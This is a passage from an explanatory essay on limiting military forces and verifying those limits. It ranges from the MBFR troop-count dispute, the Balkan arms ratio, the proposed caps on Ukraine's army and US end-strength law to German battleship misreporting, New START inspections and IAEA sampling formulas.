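To reach a ceiling of 700,000 ground troops, the Pact would have had to withdraw 115,000 by its own count and 256,000 by NATO's. If it withdrew 115,000, it could announce that it had complied, but NATO would still count 841,000 and see a violation from the first day. Satisfying NATO would have left the Pact with 559,000 by its own count, far below the level NATO was allowed.

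The Pact's preferred method would not have avoided the problem either. A 15 per cent cut in ground troops meant about 122,000 men by one count and 143,000 by the other. The gap between these figures is smaller, but the two sides would still have disagreed by more than 100,000 about how many soldiers remained, so a later check would have had no agreed total to compare with.

The Pact may have lied about its troop numbers, or NATO may have overestimated them. The two sides may also have counted different people, since an army can leave construction troops, or soldiers in jobs that civilians do elsewhere, out of its total. A full breakdown by unit would have helped show which explanation was right. But it would also have told NATO how the Pact organised its forces, and if it had confirmed NATO's total, Moscow would have had to admit that its own figures were false. Satellites were of limited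 use because, although they could photograph tanks in a depot, they couldn't see soldiers inside barracks.

NATO's proposal for the tank army suggests a partial solution. Observers can watch a particular unit leave with its 1,700 tanks without agreeing on how many soldiers the Pact has in total. This is enough to check a withdrawal but not to enforce a ceiling, because the Soviet Union could bring in other soldiers later and there would be no agreed total to compare them against.

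The two sides never reconciled their counts. They also disagreed about the method, and in December 1979 the Soviets held up the talks over NATO's plan to place new nuclear missiles in Europe. The talks ended in February 1989 without a treaty. The CFE negotiations replaced them and produced limits on tanks and other heavy equipment, which are easier to count than soldiers.

### A default ratio in the Balkans

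The Dayton accords, which ended the war in Bosnia in 1995, gave Yugoslavia (by then only Serbia and Montenegro), Croatia, and Bosnia and Herzegovina 180 days to agree on their own arms limits. If they failed, a ratio of 5:2:2 would apply, roughly in line with their populations. A default like this makes stalling less useful, because a government that refuses to agree gets a ceiling anyway.

The parties signed the Agreement on Sub-Regional Arms Control in Florence on 14 June 1996, with limits in that ratio.

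| Equipment | Yugoslavia | Croatia | Bosnia and Herzegovina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 1,025 | 410 | 410 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 850 | 340 | 340 |
| Artillery pieces | 3,750 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Combat aircraft | 155 | 62 | 62 |
| Attack helicopters | 53 | 21 | 21 |

A ratio based on population ignores who might fight on whose side, so it can be less neutral than it looks. Yugoslavia was allowed more tanks than Croatia and Bosnia together. Bosnia's share was split, with two thirds for the Bosniak-Croat Federation and one third for Republika Srpska, the Serb part of the country. If Republika Srpska had joined Yugoslavia in a new war against Croatia and the Federation, the Serb side would have been allowed about 1,160 tanks and its opponents about 680.

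The parties completed their reductions by 1997. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) supervised the agreement until 2015, when the parties took over. There were then four of them, as Montenegro had become independent in 2006. Serbia kept 948 of Yugoslavia's 1,025 tanks and Montenegro got the other 77, so the limits for Croatia and Bosnia did not have to change. The CFE Treaty's limits for two blocs were much harder to adapt because its members had changed sides.

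The agreement also had help that most ceilings lack, because the region had just come out of a war and NATO-led troops were in Bosnia. Its success is therefore weak evidence that a ratio would hold between rivals without an outside force watching them.

### Proposed caps on Ukraine's army

Russia has tried to limit the size of Ukraine's army since the first months of its full-scale invasion. All the figures below are for Ukraine alone, so the proposals are more like terms dictated by a winner than like the Washington treaty. But Ukraine has not lost the war, and the proposed number has risen during the talks.

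| Date | Proposal | Size of Ukraine's forces |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Russia's demand at the Istanbul talks | 85,000 |
| 2022 | Ukraine's offer at the Istanbul talks | 250,000 |
| November 2025 | US 28-point plan | 600,000 |
| November 2025 | British, French and German counter-proposal | 800,000 |
| November 2025 | Revised US plan after talks with Ukraine | 800,000 |

The Istanbul figures are less certain than the rest. DeCamp (2026) gives them as reported positions in *Ukraine Wants Western Funding for 800,000-Strong Military for 10 Years After War*, while President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has said Russia wanted a limit of 40,000 or 50,000 in 2022. By either account, Russia wanted Ukraine's army to be too small to resist another invasion, and the two sides were at least 165,000 troops apart.

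The cap of 800,000 on Ukraine's army came out of talks in Geneva in November 2025. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine agrees to cap its army at 800,000* cites a Financial Times report in which unnamed Ukrainian officials said Kyiv had accepted it. Ukraine did not confirm this publicly, and had long called any limit on its forces a "red line". But according to Zavadska's *FT: Ukraine agrees to limit army size*, deputy foreign minister Serhiy Kyslytsia did say that the Americans had dropped the limit of 600,000.

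Figures for the size of Ukraine's forces differ, so it is unclear how much the 800,000 cap would reduce them. The Kyiv Independent put their wartime strength at about 900,000, which would make the cap a cut of about 100,000. In Censor.NET's *In new peace plan, number of Armed Forces personnel is 800,000*, Zelenskyy calls 800,000 the actual size of the army, which would make the cap a freeze, though the same article says he gave a figure of 880,000 in January 2025. The difference may come from who counts as a member of the armed forces. The negotiators did not publish the full revised plan, so outsiders could not tell whether it settled that question.

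Ukraine's main objection is that its army is its best protection against another attack. Zelenskyy said at a March 2025 summit that the army's size and strength would always be a key guarantee of the country's security (Japan Today, *Europeans back strong Ukraine army, differ on future 'reassurance force'*). Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, spoke of a force of 500,000 to 1 million as the first line of defence after a deal. A cap of 800,000 falls within her range, so it might not constrain Ukraine much in peacetime. It would matter more if Russia, which would have no cap, began to mobilise again, because Ukraine would have to choose between keeping to the limit and preparing for an attack.

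Since then, Ukraine's supporters have used 800,000 as a target. On 15 December 2025, European leaders meeting in Berlin promised lasting support for an army that should stay at that size in peacetime, according to Kommersant's *ЕС настаивает на численности ВСУ в 800 тыс. в мирное время* (2025). A promise to help pay for 800,000 soldiers does not forbid Ukraine to have 810,000, so both sides can accept the same number while disagreeing about whether it is a ceiling or a size Ukraine's allies should help it maintain.

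A shortage of money may limit Ukraine's army before any treaty does. In October 2026 Zelenskyy said he wanted to keep 800,000 soldiers if he had the funds, and that the army could be smaller if Ukraine joined NATO, according to 24 Канал's *Зеленский ответил, будет ли Украина сокращать армию заради мира* (2026). The next month a senior Ukrainian source told AFP that Kyiv was seeking at least ten years of funding for an army of that size, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine seeks postwar funding to maintain 800,000-strong army* reports. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Correct'* reported a projected gap of €70 billion in Ukraine's finances for 2027.

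The number also depends on what other countries would do if Russia attacked again, because weaker security guarantees mean Ukraine needs more soldiers of its own. The Kyiv Independent's *US rules out troops, military bases in Ukraine under post-war security guarantees* (2026) reports that American negotiators were offering guarantees modelled on NATO's promise of collective defence, but would not station troops in Ukraine. Zelenskyy said he had not yet seen on paper how the arrangement would work. Russia opposes both strong guarantees and a large Ukrainian army, so a concession on one would not settle the dispute over the other.

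Talks resumed in Abu Dhabi on 10 November 2026, after a break that began in February. WKNO's *U.S.-mediated talks on ending Russia-Ukraine war begin in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that, at the start, Vladimir Putin still demanded strict limits on Ukraine's military and Zelenskyy rejected any limits. The talks produced an agreement on a large prisoner exchange but no major breakthrough, according to The Irish Times' *US envoys to meet Putin and Zelenskiy after peace talks end* (2026). One Ukrainian negotiator saw a chance of a solution before the new year. At the end of November there was no deal, and no cap on Ukraine's army was in force.

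## Limiting a country's own forces and defence spending by law

Ukraine has to negotiate the size of its army with other governments. In the United States, Congress limits the size of the armed forces every year, usually in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law on military policy. But the Pentagon, which is subject to these limits, proposes the numbers, recruits the troops and counts them.

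The main rule is section 115 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Personnel strengths*. Congress must authorise an end strength for each service except the Coast Guard, and another for each part of the reserves. The services must meet those numbers on 30 September, the last day of the fiscal year.

For fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the Pentagon asked for 40,100 more active-duty troops. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) gives the figures in the first three columns below. The last column shows 3 per cent of the 2026 level, the most by which the Secretary of Defense may let a service exceed its limit.

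| Service | 2026 limit | 2027 proposal | Increase | Permitted overrun on 2026 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 454,000 | 469,000 | 15,000 | 13,620 |
| Navy | 344,600 | 356,600 | 12,000 | 10,338 |
| Marine Corps | 172,300 | 173,700 | 1,400 | 5,169 |
| Air Force | 321,500 | 330,400 | 8,900 | 9,645 |
| Space Force | 10,400 | 13,200 | 2,800 | unclear |
| Total | 1,302,800 | 1,342,900 | 40,100 | |

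The 2027 numbers had not become law by the start of December 2026. The House had passed them and a Senate committee had approved them, exactly as the Pentagon requested, so the final act will probably include them. But the two chambers were still negotiating that act in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. The services have until 30 September 2027 to reach the new levels, which makes the delay less important.

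Congress usually authorises levels close to those the Pentagon requests, so in most years the executive works under a ceiling that it largely proposed itself. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 NDAA* (2024) found that, since fiscal 2009, authorised levels had differed from the request by 0.8 per cent on average and never by more than 7 per cent.

Section 115 also bars Congress from appropriating funds for a service's active-duty troops unless it has authorised an end strength for them. This rule binds Congress more than the Pentagon, and Congress can override it in a later act. The law does restrict individual salaries for one group, dual-status technicians, who are civilian employees required to belong to the reserves. The Pentagon may not pay a technician whose post falls outside the authorised number.

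### What a single count allows

A limit that applies only on 30 September does not restrict the Army's size on the other 364 days. If Congress set the limit at 469,000, the Army could keep 480,000 soldiers from October to August, discharge 11,000 in September, and still comply.

If the Army kept 11,000 soldiers above its end strength for eleven months, it would probably run out of pay money before the year ended. A draft spending bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) provides $56.05 billion for active-duty Army pay and related costs, or about $119,500 per soldier at a strength of 469,000. At that rate, the extra soldiers would cost about $1.2 billion. The pay budget therefore limits the Army's size during the year, while the end strength mostly determines its size at the end.

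The Secretary of Defense must also set target levels for the end of December, March and June. But the secretary chooses both the targets and how far a service may deviate from them, and only has to notify the armed services committees. The targets are useful for planning, but they give Congress little extra control.

The U.S. Congress can also authorise an average strength for the year, as it did in fiscal 1985 for the Selected Reserve, the reservists who train regularly with units. By that measure, the army in the example would have a strength of about 479,100, well over its limit. An average is harder to manipulate at year-end, but it requires reliable counts throughout the year.

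### Counting reservists

A reservist can be a civilian one month and a full-time soldier the next, so section 115 needs separate rules for reservists who go on active duty.

- Reservists whom the government calls up for a war or national emergency do not count towards active-duty end strength. Those on active duty for training don't count either.
- Reservists who volunteer for full-time operational support have their own cap. It applies at any given time, so the Army cannot exceed it in July and recover by September.
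- Volunteers who stay too long generally move into the main active-duty count. This happens if their orders run for more than three years, or if they have served more than 1,825 of the previous 2,190 days, which is five years out of six.

A volunteer who serves 300 days a year for six years reaches 1,800 days and is left out of the main count, while one who serves 305 days a year reaches 1,830 and is included. Without this rule, a service could fill permanent jobs with reservists on repeated temporary orders.

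The exclusion for emergencies is much larger. If the Army discharges 5,000 regular soldiers and calls up 5,000 reservists to replace them, its active-duty end strength falls by 5,000 while the number of people on duty stays the same. The exclusion makes sense because countries keep reserves so that they can expand their forces quickly, but it makes end strength a poor guide to how many people are serving during a war.

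### Overruns, waivers and minimums

The U.S. Code (1995) let the secretary exceed a service's active-duty limit in peacetime by only 0.5 per cent, the same margin Congress gave in 1990 for Operation Desert Shield, the build-up before the Gulf War. The margin is now 3 per cent, and the secretary has to find that using it is in the national interest.

As the table shows, this would let the Air Force and Marine Corps carry out all their proposed growth under their 2026 limits, while the Army would fall 1,380 short and the Navy 1,662 short. It is less clear whether the 3 per cent margin covers the Space Force. The Congressional Research Service describes it as covering any service, but section 115 now lists the Space Force separately, and the wording of the margin refers to the other services' limits.

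The civilian head of a military department, such as the Secretary of the Army, can approve a deviation of up to 2 per cent, which counts towards the 3 per cent. A department that goes beyond 2 per cent must tell the congressional defence committees promptly and report again at least every 90 days, explaining the effects on its budget and readiness. Section 115 sets no fine or automatic cut.

The U.S. Code's *Suspension of end-strength and other strength limitations in time of war* lets the President waive any end strength for a fiscal year if a war or national emergency is still in effect when the year ends. Once the war or emergency is over, the President can delay the return of the limit by about six months. Until December 2001, the President could only postpone a limit until 30 November of the next fiscal year.

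This exception can apply for a long time, because national emergencies can be renewed. George W. Bush declared one three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and presidents kept renewing it for more than two decades. For much of this century, therefore, the ceiling has held mainly because presidents and Congress roughly agreed on the size of the force and because Congress controls the pay budget.

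Congress has also set minimum troop levels. In 2016, the Obama administration wanted to cut the Army from 475,000 soldiers to 460,000, but the House voted for 480,000 and a new minimum. *How Big Should the Army Be?* (Kapp, Feickert and colleagues, 2016) reproduces the White House's objection that this would take money from training and equipment and risk a "hollow force", with units that existed on paper but were not ready to fight. Congress settled on 476,000.

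A minimum troop level is harder to enforce than a maximum because a volunteer military can stop recruiting but can't make people enlist. In 2023 the Senate Armed Services Committee recommended lower troop numbers than the Pentagon wanted, warning that "unreachable" targets would encourage the services to lower recruiting standards. In December 2022 Congress had repealed a permanent section of law on end-strength levels. It still sets minimums periodically, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026).

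A headcount also makes no distinction by rank, although a colonel costs much more than a private. RAND's *Authorized Strength* describes further limits on how many officers may hold each senior rank. A service with fewer colonels than it is allowed can use the difference for more lieutenant colonels or majors, but not for generals. Like the sublimits in SALT II, these limits apply within the overall total, and they stop a service from filling its allowance with expensive officers.

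### Caps on troops abroad

End strength does not control where troops serve, so Congress has used separate caps for that.

In the early 1980s many senators thought that European allies were spending too little on defence. In 1984, Senator Sam Nunn proposed withdrawing up to 90,000 American troops unless the allies did more. The Senate rejected his proposal, but Congress passed a ceiling of 326,414 on American troops in the European NATO states. The number there had ranged from about 116,000 in 1950 to nearly 400,000 around the time the Berlin Wall went up, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress.

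The U.S. Congress's *Department of Defense Authorization Act, 1985* (1984) applied the ceiling to personnel assigned to duty ashore, which left out sailors on ships. A later worldwide limit of 203,000 covers only service members on permanent duty ashore outside the United States, and only at the end of the fiscal year. Units that rotate through a country for a few months can therefore go uncounted.

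Four decades later, Congress set a floor on US troop numbers in Europe because it feared that a president would withdraw too many. Under the NDAA for fiscal 2026, the total in US European Command's area may not stay below 76,000 for more than 45 days. The wording in the Washington Examiner's *NDAA draft would limit Pentagon’s ability to reduce European presence* (2025) covers troops "permanently stationed in or deployed to" the area, so rotating units count. A dip of more than 45 days between annual counts also breaks the rule, even if the total is high enough on 30 September.

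To go below the floor, the Pentagon must consult NATO allies and, as Stars and Stripes (2025) reported, analyse the effect on the alliance's war plans, the costs of moving troops and equipment, and the risk of nuclear proliferation. It must then send its assessments to Congress and wait 60 days. The House Armed Services Committee's *Countering Other Adversaries Legislative Summary* accordingly describes the provision as a duty to assess the effect on US security before going below 76,000.

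El Cronista's *US troops are leaving Germany as Donald Trump meets Vladimir Putin* gives the latest official count as about 78,000 on 30 September 2026. A further cut of 5,000 would leave 73,000, 3,000 below the floor. The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026) reports that allies now expect a cut of about that size, though part of it may overlap with a withdrawal already under way. The Pentagon's review included a risk assessment and the views of allies, so the administration could argue that it had met most of the conditions.

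There may be an easier way around the floor, since it may already have lapsed. Großwald's *Pentagon Options Would Withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 US Troops From Europe* (2026) argues that the restriction applies only to funds for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September. Reports from November still treat the floor as binding, so its status is uncertain. A limit attached to one year's funds lapses unless lawmakers renew it for the next year.

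### Colombia, Afghanistan and Syria

The easiest way to keep a deployment under a troop cap is to send contractors instead of troops. When Congress paid for a large anti-drug programme in Colombia in 2000, it tried to prevent this by capping military personnel at 500 and contractors at 300. It changed the caps to 400 each in 2002 and raised them to 800 troops and 600 contractors in 2004.

Capping both soldiers and contractors stops the Pentagon from replacing soldiers with an unlimited number of contractors. But anyone reading the law could see that the contractor cap in Colombia covered only American civilians, so a company could hire pilots or mechanics from other countries without counting them toward the cap.

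The gaps in Afghanistan and Syria were harder to see. The limits there were White House orders, not acts of Congress. By early 2017 the limit in Afghanistan was about 8,400 troops. News organisations then reported that the real number was much higher, and on 30 August 2017 the Pentagon acknowledged that about 11,000 were there. Its public figure had left out many troops on short assignments and some who overlapped with their replacements.

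The limit also changed who deployed. General John Nicholson, the US commander in Afghanistan, told senators in February 2017 that a helicopter brigade had arrived without its own mechanics. The mechanics stayed in Kansas, and contractors repaired the helicopters at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. The cap reduced the number of soldiers in Afghanistan but raised the cost of the mission and left the mechanics with less practice.

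The official limit on US troops in Syria was 503. At a press briefing in October 2017, an American general said about 4,000 were there, then corrected himself to about 500. That December, the Pentagon put the number at roughly 2,000. In December 2024, the Pentagon again raised its public figure, disclosing that it had about 2,000 troops in Syria after saying for months that it had 900. It described the additional troops as temporary forces.

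Secrecy can protect soldiers, and some of these differences came from long-standing counting rules. But James Jeffrey, a former US envoy for Syria, said in 2020 that officials had also kept the true number from their own leaders. A president who relies on subordinates for the count can have some of the same trouble checking it as a foreign inspector would.

### Civilian staff and contractors

The US government has also capped the number of civilians it employs, with similar results. In a 1977 report, GAO called these ceilings a barrier to effective manpower management. Managers with funded work but no room under the ceiling used contractors, overtime and temporary staff, even when permanent employees would have cost less.

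Congress waived the Pentagon's civilian personnel ceilings for fiscal 1985 and later told the department to manage civilian staff according to workload and available funds instead of a maximum headcount. A budget works better than a headcount limit for saving money, because hiring contractors also uses up the budget, but it works worse for limiting how much of the government's work private companies do.

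To control the number of civilians and contractors together, Congress needs to know how many contractors there are and what they cost. In 2012 it required the Pentagon to find savings in both groups to go with its cuts in military personnel. GAO reported in December 2015 that the Pentagon had not provided complete information on contractors. The Pentagon pays for many services by the job, so it may not know how many people a company uses.

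The Pentagon compared the costs of civilian employees and contractors in a study that GAO reviewed in 2018, and found that neither group was consistently cheaper. Which group cost less depended on the job, the place and the skills required. GAO also found that the comparison left out some costs.

According to the U.S. Code, Congress told the Pentagon in 1974 to use the least costly form of manpower that met military needs. It also asked for a full justification whenever the department converted jobs between military, civilian and contract staff. The least-cost instruction addresses total cost more directly than a cap on any one group does.

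### When replacing soldiers stops saving money

Suppose Congress lowers the Army's end strength by 10,000 soldiers. At $119,500 per soldier, the Army spends about $1.195 billion less a year on pay and related costs. It then hires contractors to do some of the work.

If s is the share of the 10,000 soldiers that contractors replace, and c is the yearly price of one contractor, the annual saving is:

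10,000 × ($119,500 − s × c)

The saving is zero when s = $119,500 ÷ c. The contractor prices below are assumptions and include everything the government pays the company, including overheads and profit.

| Price of one contractor | Share at which the saving disappears | Saving if contractors replace half |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 80% | $445 million |
| $200,000 | 60% | $195 million |
| $250,000 | 48% | −$55 million |
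| $300,000 | 40% | −$305 million |

If each contractor costs $200,000, the government breaks even when it hires about 5,975 of them. If it hires more, it spends more than before, even though the Army's official strength is still 10,000 lower. A legislator who looks only at end strength would see the same reduction in every row.

The result is sensitive to the cost of a soldier. Kapp and colleagues note that additional troops also need training, equipment and travel, and add to the later cost of veterans' benefits. If the full saving is $160,000 per soldier, the break-even share at a contractor price of $200,000 rises from 60 to 80 per cent. But the average overstates the saving if most of the soldiers who leave are junior and low-paid.

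Fewer contractors may be able to do the same support work, because soldiers spend part of their time on training and other military duties. If four contractors can replace five soldiers, the break-even share at $200,000 rises from 60 to 75 per cent. But contractors can't replace soldiers in combat, and the Army may have trouble giving those jobs back to soldiers if it needs to fight.

In the first year, if the 10,000 soldiers leave evenly over the year, the Army saves only about half of their annual cost, or $598 million. If the contractors start on the first day at $200,000 each, 2,988 of them, equal to only 30 per cent of the soldiers being removed, use up the whole saving. The count on 30 September still shows the full cut.

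### Caps in dollars

Congress can cap what the military may spend on soldiers, civilians and contractors together, instead of choosing which group to limit. The Budget Control Act of 2011 did this for fiscal years 2012 to 2021, with separate limits on defence and other programmes for most of that period. The caps applied to budget authority, which is legal permission to commit money, so money committed under one year's cap could be paid out in later years.

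The act had an automatic penalty called sequestration. If Congress appropriated more for defence than the cap allowed, the White House budget office had to cancel the excess by cutting most defence accounts by the same percentage. For example, if the cap was $550 billion and Congress approved $561 billion, the office would have to cut $11 billion, or 2 per cent. If the President exempted $140 billion of military pay, the $11 billion would have to come from the remaining $421 billion, a cut of 2.6 per cent.

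The penalty took effect in 2013, after a congressional committee failed to agree on a plan to reduce the deficit. It cut the Pentagon's budget by about $37 billion that year. Hundreds of thousands of civilian employees had to take six days of unpaid leave, while military pay was exempt. Equal percentage cuts are simple to calculate, but they reduce funding for urgent repairs and wasteful projects at the same rate.

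Congress designed the automatic cuts in the US Budget Control Act of 2011 to be unattractive enough to make it reach a deal. It did reach deals, but the resulting laws, passed in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019, raised the caps. An automatic penalty works only until the legislature changes the law behind it, and a defence cap is especially vulnerable because many legislators want to spend more on defence.

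Even so, the caps affected the size of the Army. Kapp and colleagues quote a report in which a Senate committee blamed the act for the Army's plan to shrink to 450,000 soldiers by 2018. A newer law capped defence spending at $886.35 billion in fiscal 2024 and $895.21 billion in fiscal 2025. The Pentagon then asked for 7,800 fewer active-duty troops for 2025 than Congress had authorised for 2024. It also blamed weak recruiting, so the cap was probably only part of the reason.

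### The war account outside the cap

The Budget Control Act's cap did not limit war funding. If both Congress and the President labelled an amount as funding for Overseas Contingency Operations (OCO), the cap rose by the same amount. This let the government pay for an unexpected war without cutting other spending. It also meant that routine maintenance counted towards the cap if it was funded through the regular budget, but not if it was funded as OCO.

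In 2018 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which does economic analysis for Congress, estimated that from 2006 to 2018 an average of more than $50 billion a year of the war budget (in 2019 dollars) paid for lasting activities that had little to do with a particular war. That yearly average was more than the Pentagon lost to the automatic cuts of 2013.

The caps can be only part of the explanation, because CBO's period begins five years before the act. War funding was already easier to get than regular funding, and deciding which spending belonged to a war required judgement. A base in the Gulf might support operations in Afghanistan one year and remain open after they ended. The caps gave both branches another reason to define war spending as broadly as possible.

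In 2019 the Trump administration stopped disguising ordinary defence costs as war costs. It requested about $98 billion for them in the war account, under the label "OCO for base", so that its regular request would fit under the cap. Congress raised the caps instead. The war exemption had failed to limit spending because Congress and the administration both wanted the money and also decided which spending qualified.

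The caps on defence spending have expired, but the government still moves ordinary costs outside the regular budget. For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $43.4 billion for multiyear munitions contracts through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that one-time money was a poor way to pay for contracts lasting several years. Almost a year after Congress passed the previous reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only half of the defence money that law provided.

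In early December 2026, a new $350 billion defence reconciliation bill was looking less likely, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. The House and Senate had also not yet agreed on a total for regular defence spending.

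## Checking the quantity that has been declared

Congress can send in auditors when it doubts a figure from the Pentagon, but Britain had no such power over the German navy in the 1930s. An agreement the two countries signed on 17 July 1937 limited each new battleship to 35,000 tons. Each country had to report its building programme every year and give details of its largest ships four months before starting work on them. Neither had the right to board the other's ships and measure them.

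German naval staff recorded the true figures in a memo of 18 February 1938, which prosecutors later used at the Nuremberg trials. Harvard Law School Library's *Notes in German Navy records, on the size of German battleships* reproduces it.

| Ship | Tons reported to Britain | True tons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scharnhorst* | 26,000 | 31,300 | 5,300 |
| *Bismarck* | 35,000 | 41,700 | 6,700 |

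The *Scharnhorst* and the *Bismarck* were both about 20 per cent heavier than Germany declared. The *Scharnhorst* was still within the 35,000-ton limit, so Germany broke only its duty to report her weight accurately. With the *Bismarck*, Germany broke the limit as well.

Germany also understated the ships' draught (how deep they sat in the water), by 1.05 metres for the *Scharnhorst* and 0.79 metres for the *Bismarck*. A ship weighs as much as the water it pushes aside, so anyone who knows its length, width and draught can estimate its weight. For a later class of 56,200 tons, the memo gives three possible false weights, from 43,000 to 46,850 tons, each with its own false draught. One naval office advised against reporting more than Britain, Russia or Japan would soon publish, so that nobody could blame Germany for an arms race.

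Grand Admiral Erich Raeder, who had commanded the navy, did not deny the violation. In the Battleship Bismarck Website's *Grossadmiral Raeder Testimony at the Nuremberg Trials*, he says that the ships became heavier because designers added internal walls to make them harder to sink. He also says that Germany stayed within its total tonnage until the war. This is plausible, since its allowance for battleships was 183,750 tons and the four new ones actually weighed 146,000 in total. The agreement let a country exceed the 35,000-ton limit if its security required it, provided that it told the other country. Germany could have claimed this exception, but Britain would then have known to build bigger ships too.

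Outsiders had trouble estimating a ship's displacement, even when they could see the ship. The Office of Naval Intelligence's *The Cruise of the Bismarck* (1942), which the US Navy circulated 11 months after the British sank the ship, gets her length and width about right. For her standard displacement, it gives only the German figure of 35,000 tons, though it includes its own estimate of nearly 50,000 tons fully loaded. Standard displacement leaves out fuel, so an analyst who estimated the loaded weight correctly still had to guess how much to subtract.

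### New START's inspections

New START gave each side a way to check the other's figures. The United States and Russia shared a database of the number, type and location of their long-range missiles, launchers and bombers, and had to notify each other when entries changed, for example when a bomber left its home country for more than 24 hours. Russia also had to give 48 hours' warning before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory at Votkinsk, so that American satellites could watch for it. The two countries exchanged 1,800 notifications in the treaty's first year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

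Every missile and bomber also had a unique identifier. The *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* let each country choose how to mark its missiles and bombers but forbade it to change an identifier later. The identifier went on the missile's first stage, with copies on its container and, once the missile was deployed, on or beside the launcher. If an inspector found a missile whose identifier was missing from the database or listed at another base, the owner had to explain the discrepancy.

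Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed missiles or bombers, and eight were Type Two, at places such as storage depots that held only non-deployed ones. A Type One inspection of a missile base went as follows, according to the US government's article-by-article analysis, *New START ABA*:

1. The inspectors landed at an agreed point of entry and had up to four hours to name the base they wanted to see.
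2. Within an hour of the time set for naming it, the host had to restrict movement at the base. Nothing large enough to hold a missile could leave, and crews faced restrictions on opening silo doors and working on warheads.
3. The host had 24 hours to bring the inspectors to the base.
4. An escort gave the team leader a written list of how many warheads each deployed missile there carried.
5. The inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The host could put covers over them, but the number had to be evident.

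A single count was useful because the host had to commit to a figure for every missile before it knew which one the inspectors would check. Suppose a base has 50 missiles, and the host has secretly put extra warheads on five of them. Inspectors who pick one missile at random have a one-in-ten chance of finding a false figure. The host can be sure of passing only if all 50 figures are true.

The host might instead send the suspicious missiles away before the inspectors arrived. To discourage this, the treaty let the inspectors leave a land base if fewer than half of its deployed missiles were there. They could go to another base or fly home without using up one of their ten inspections. For submarine missiles the threshold was 30 per cent, since submarines spend much of their time at sea.

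South is less likely to be caught exceeding its declared number of warheads if it puts the extra ones on a few missiles, as long as those missiles have room. Suppose it has 400 missiles and wants to deploy 100 more warheads than it declares. Suppose also that all ten of the year's inspections go to missile bases, and that each is equally likely to pick any missile. If South puts one extra warhead on each of 100 missiles, the chance of catching it within a year is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 per cent. If it puts four extra warheads on each of 25 missiles instead, the chance falls to 48 per cent in the first year and reaches 72 per cent after two.

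Real inspectors could choose a base where satellite images had raised suspicions instead of picking one at random, which would improve their chances of finding a violation. The prospect of being caught was also meant to keep both sides honest. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start* quotes Edward Warner, a US negotiator, telling senators that each side would know the other had a "significant capability to uncover discrepancies". Satellites alone could not replace inspections. After inspections stopped, the United States could no longer confirm that Russia was within the warhead limit, according to NTI's *The End of New START*.

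American critics of New START wanted more inspections. START I had allowed 28 a year, and the Heritage Foundation's *New START* counts twelve types of inspection and exhibition under START I, few of which the new treaty kept. Supporters answered that there were fewer places left to inspect. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes Admiral Mike Mullen, then the highest-ranking US officer, as saying that New START allowed almost twice as many inspections per facility as START I.

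New START's 18 annual inspections for 35 Russian sites come to 0.51 per site, about a quarter more than START I's 0.40 (28 inspections for 70 sites). Mullen's figure holds only if each Type One inspection counts as two, because it covered what had taken two visits under START I. New START then had the equivalent of 28 inspections, or 0.80 per site. This is a fair way to measure how much information the inspectors gained, but they still made only 18 surprise visits a year.

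### How many items to check

New START fixed the number of inspections, and the chance of catching a cheat followed from it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not secretly take nuclear material from civilian plants to make weapons. It instead chooses the chance of catching a cheat that it wants, then calculates how many items to check.

Suppose a plant declares N sealed cans of plutonium, and its operator has emptied d of them. Inspectors open n cans at random, and β is the chance that they miss all the empty ones.

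The first empty can escapes if it is among the N − n cans that nobody opens, so its chance of escaping is (N − n)/N. If it does, the second has to be among the N − n − 1 remaining unopened cans, out of N − 1 cans in total. Continuing in this way for all d empty cans gives the exact answer:

β = (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − d + 1)/(N − d + 1)

This is awkward to solve for n. But when d is small compared with the number of unopened cans, every fraction is close to the first one, which is 1 − n/N. Treating them all as equal gives:

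β ≈ (1 − n/N)^d

Taking the d-th root of both sides and rearranging gives the formula for the number of checks:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

If the plant has 500 cans and the inspectors accept a 10 per cent chance of missing every empty one, then N = 500 and β = 0.1. If ten cans are empty, 0.1^(1/10) is about 0.794, so n is 500 × 0.206, or about 103. If only one is empty, n is 500 × 0.9, or 450.

The inspectors do not know d, the number of false items, so they have to choose the smallest amount of cheating they want to be able to catch. The IAEA bases this on a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly what a state would need for one bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute* describes the agency's measure as the chance of finding at least one false item when there are enough of them to supply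 that quantity. The value of d therefore depends on how much material each can holds.

| Plutonium in each can | Cans a cheat must empty to get 8 kg | Cans to check out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 1 | 450 |
| 4 kg | 2 | 342 |
| 1.6 kg | 5 | 185 |
| 0.8 kg | 10 | 103 |
| 0.16 kg | 50 | 23 |

The approximation is slightly cautious. For ten empty cans, the exact formula requires 102 checks instead of 103.

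A longer list needs many more checks only when inspectors must find a small number of false items in it. If 2 per cent of the cans are empty, they need 103 checks for a list of 500 cans and 114 for a list of 5,000. But to catch a cheat who empties only ten of the 5,000 cans, they need about 1,029.

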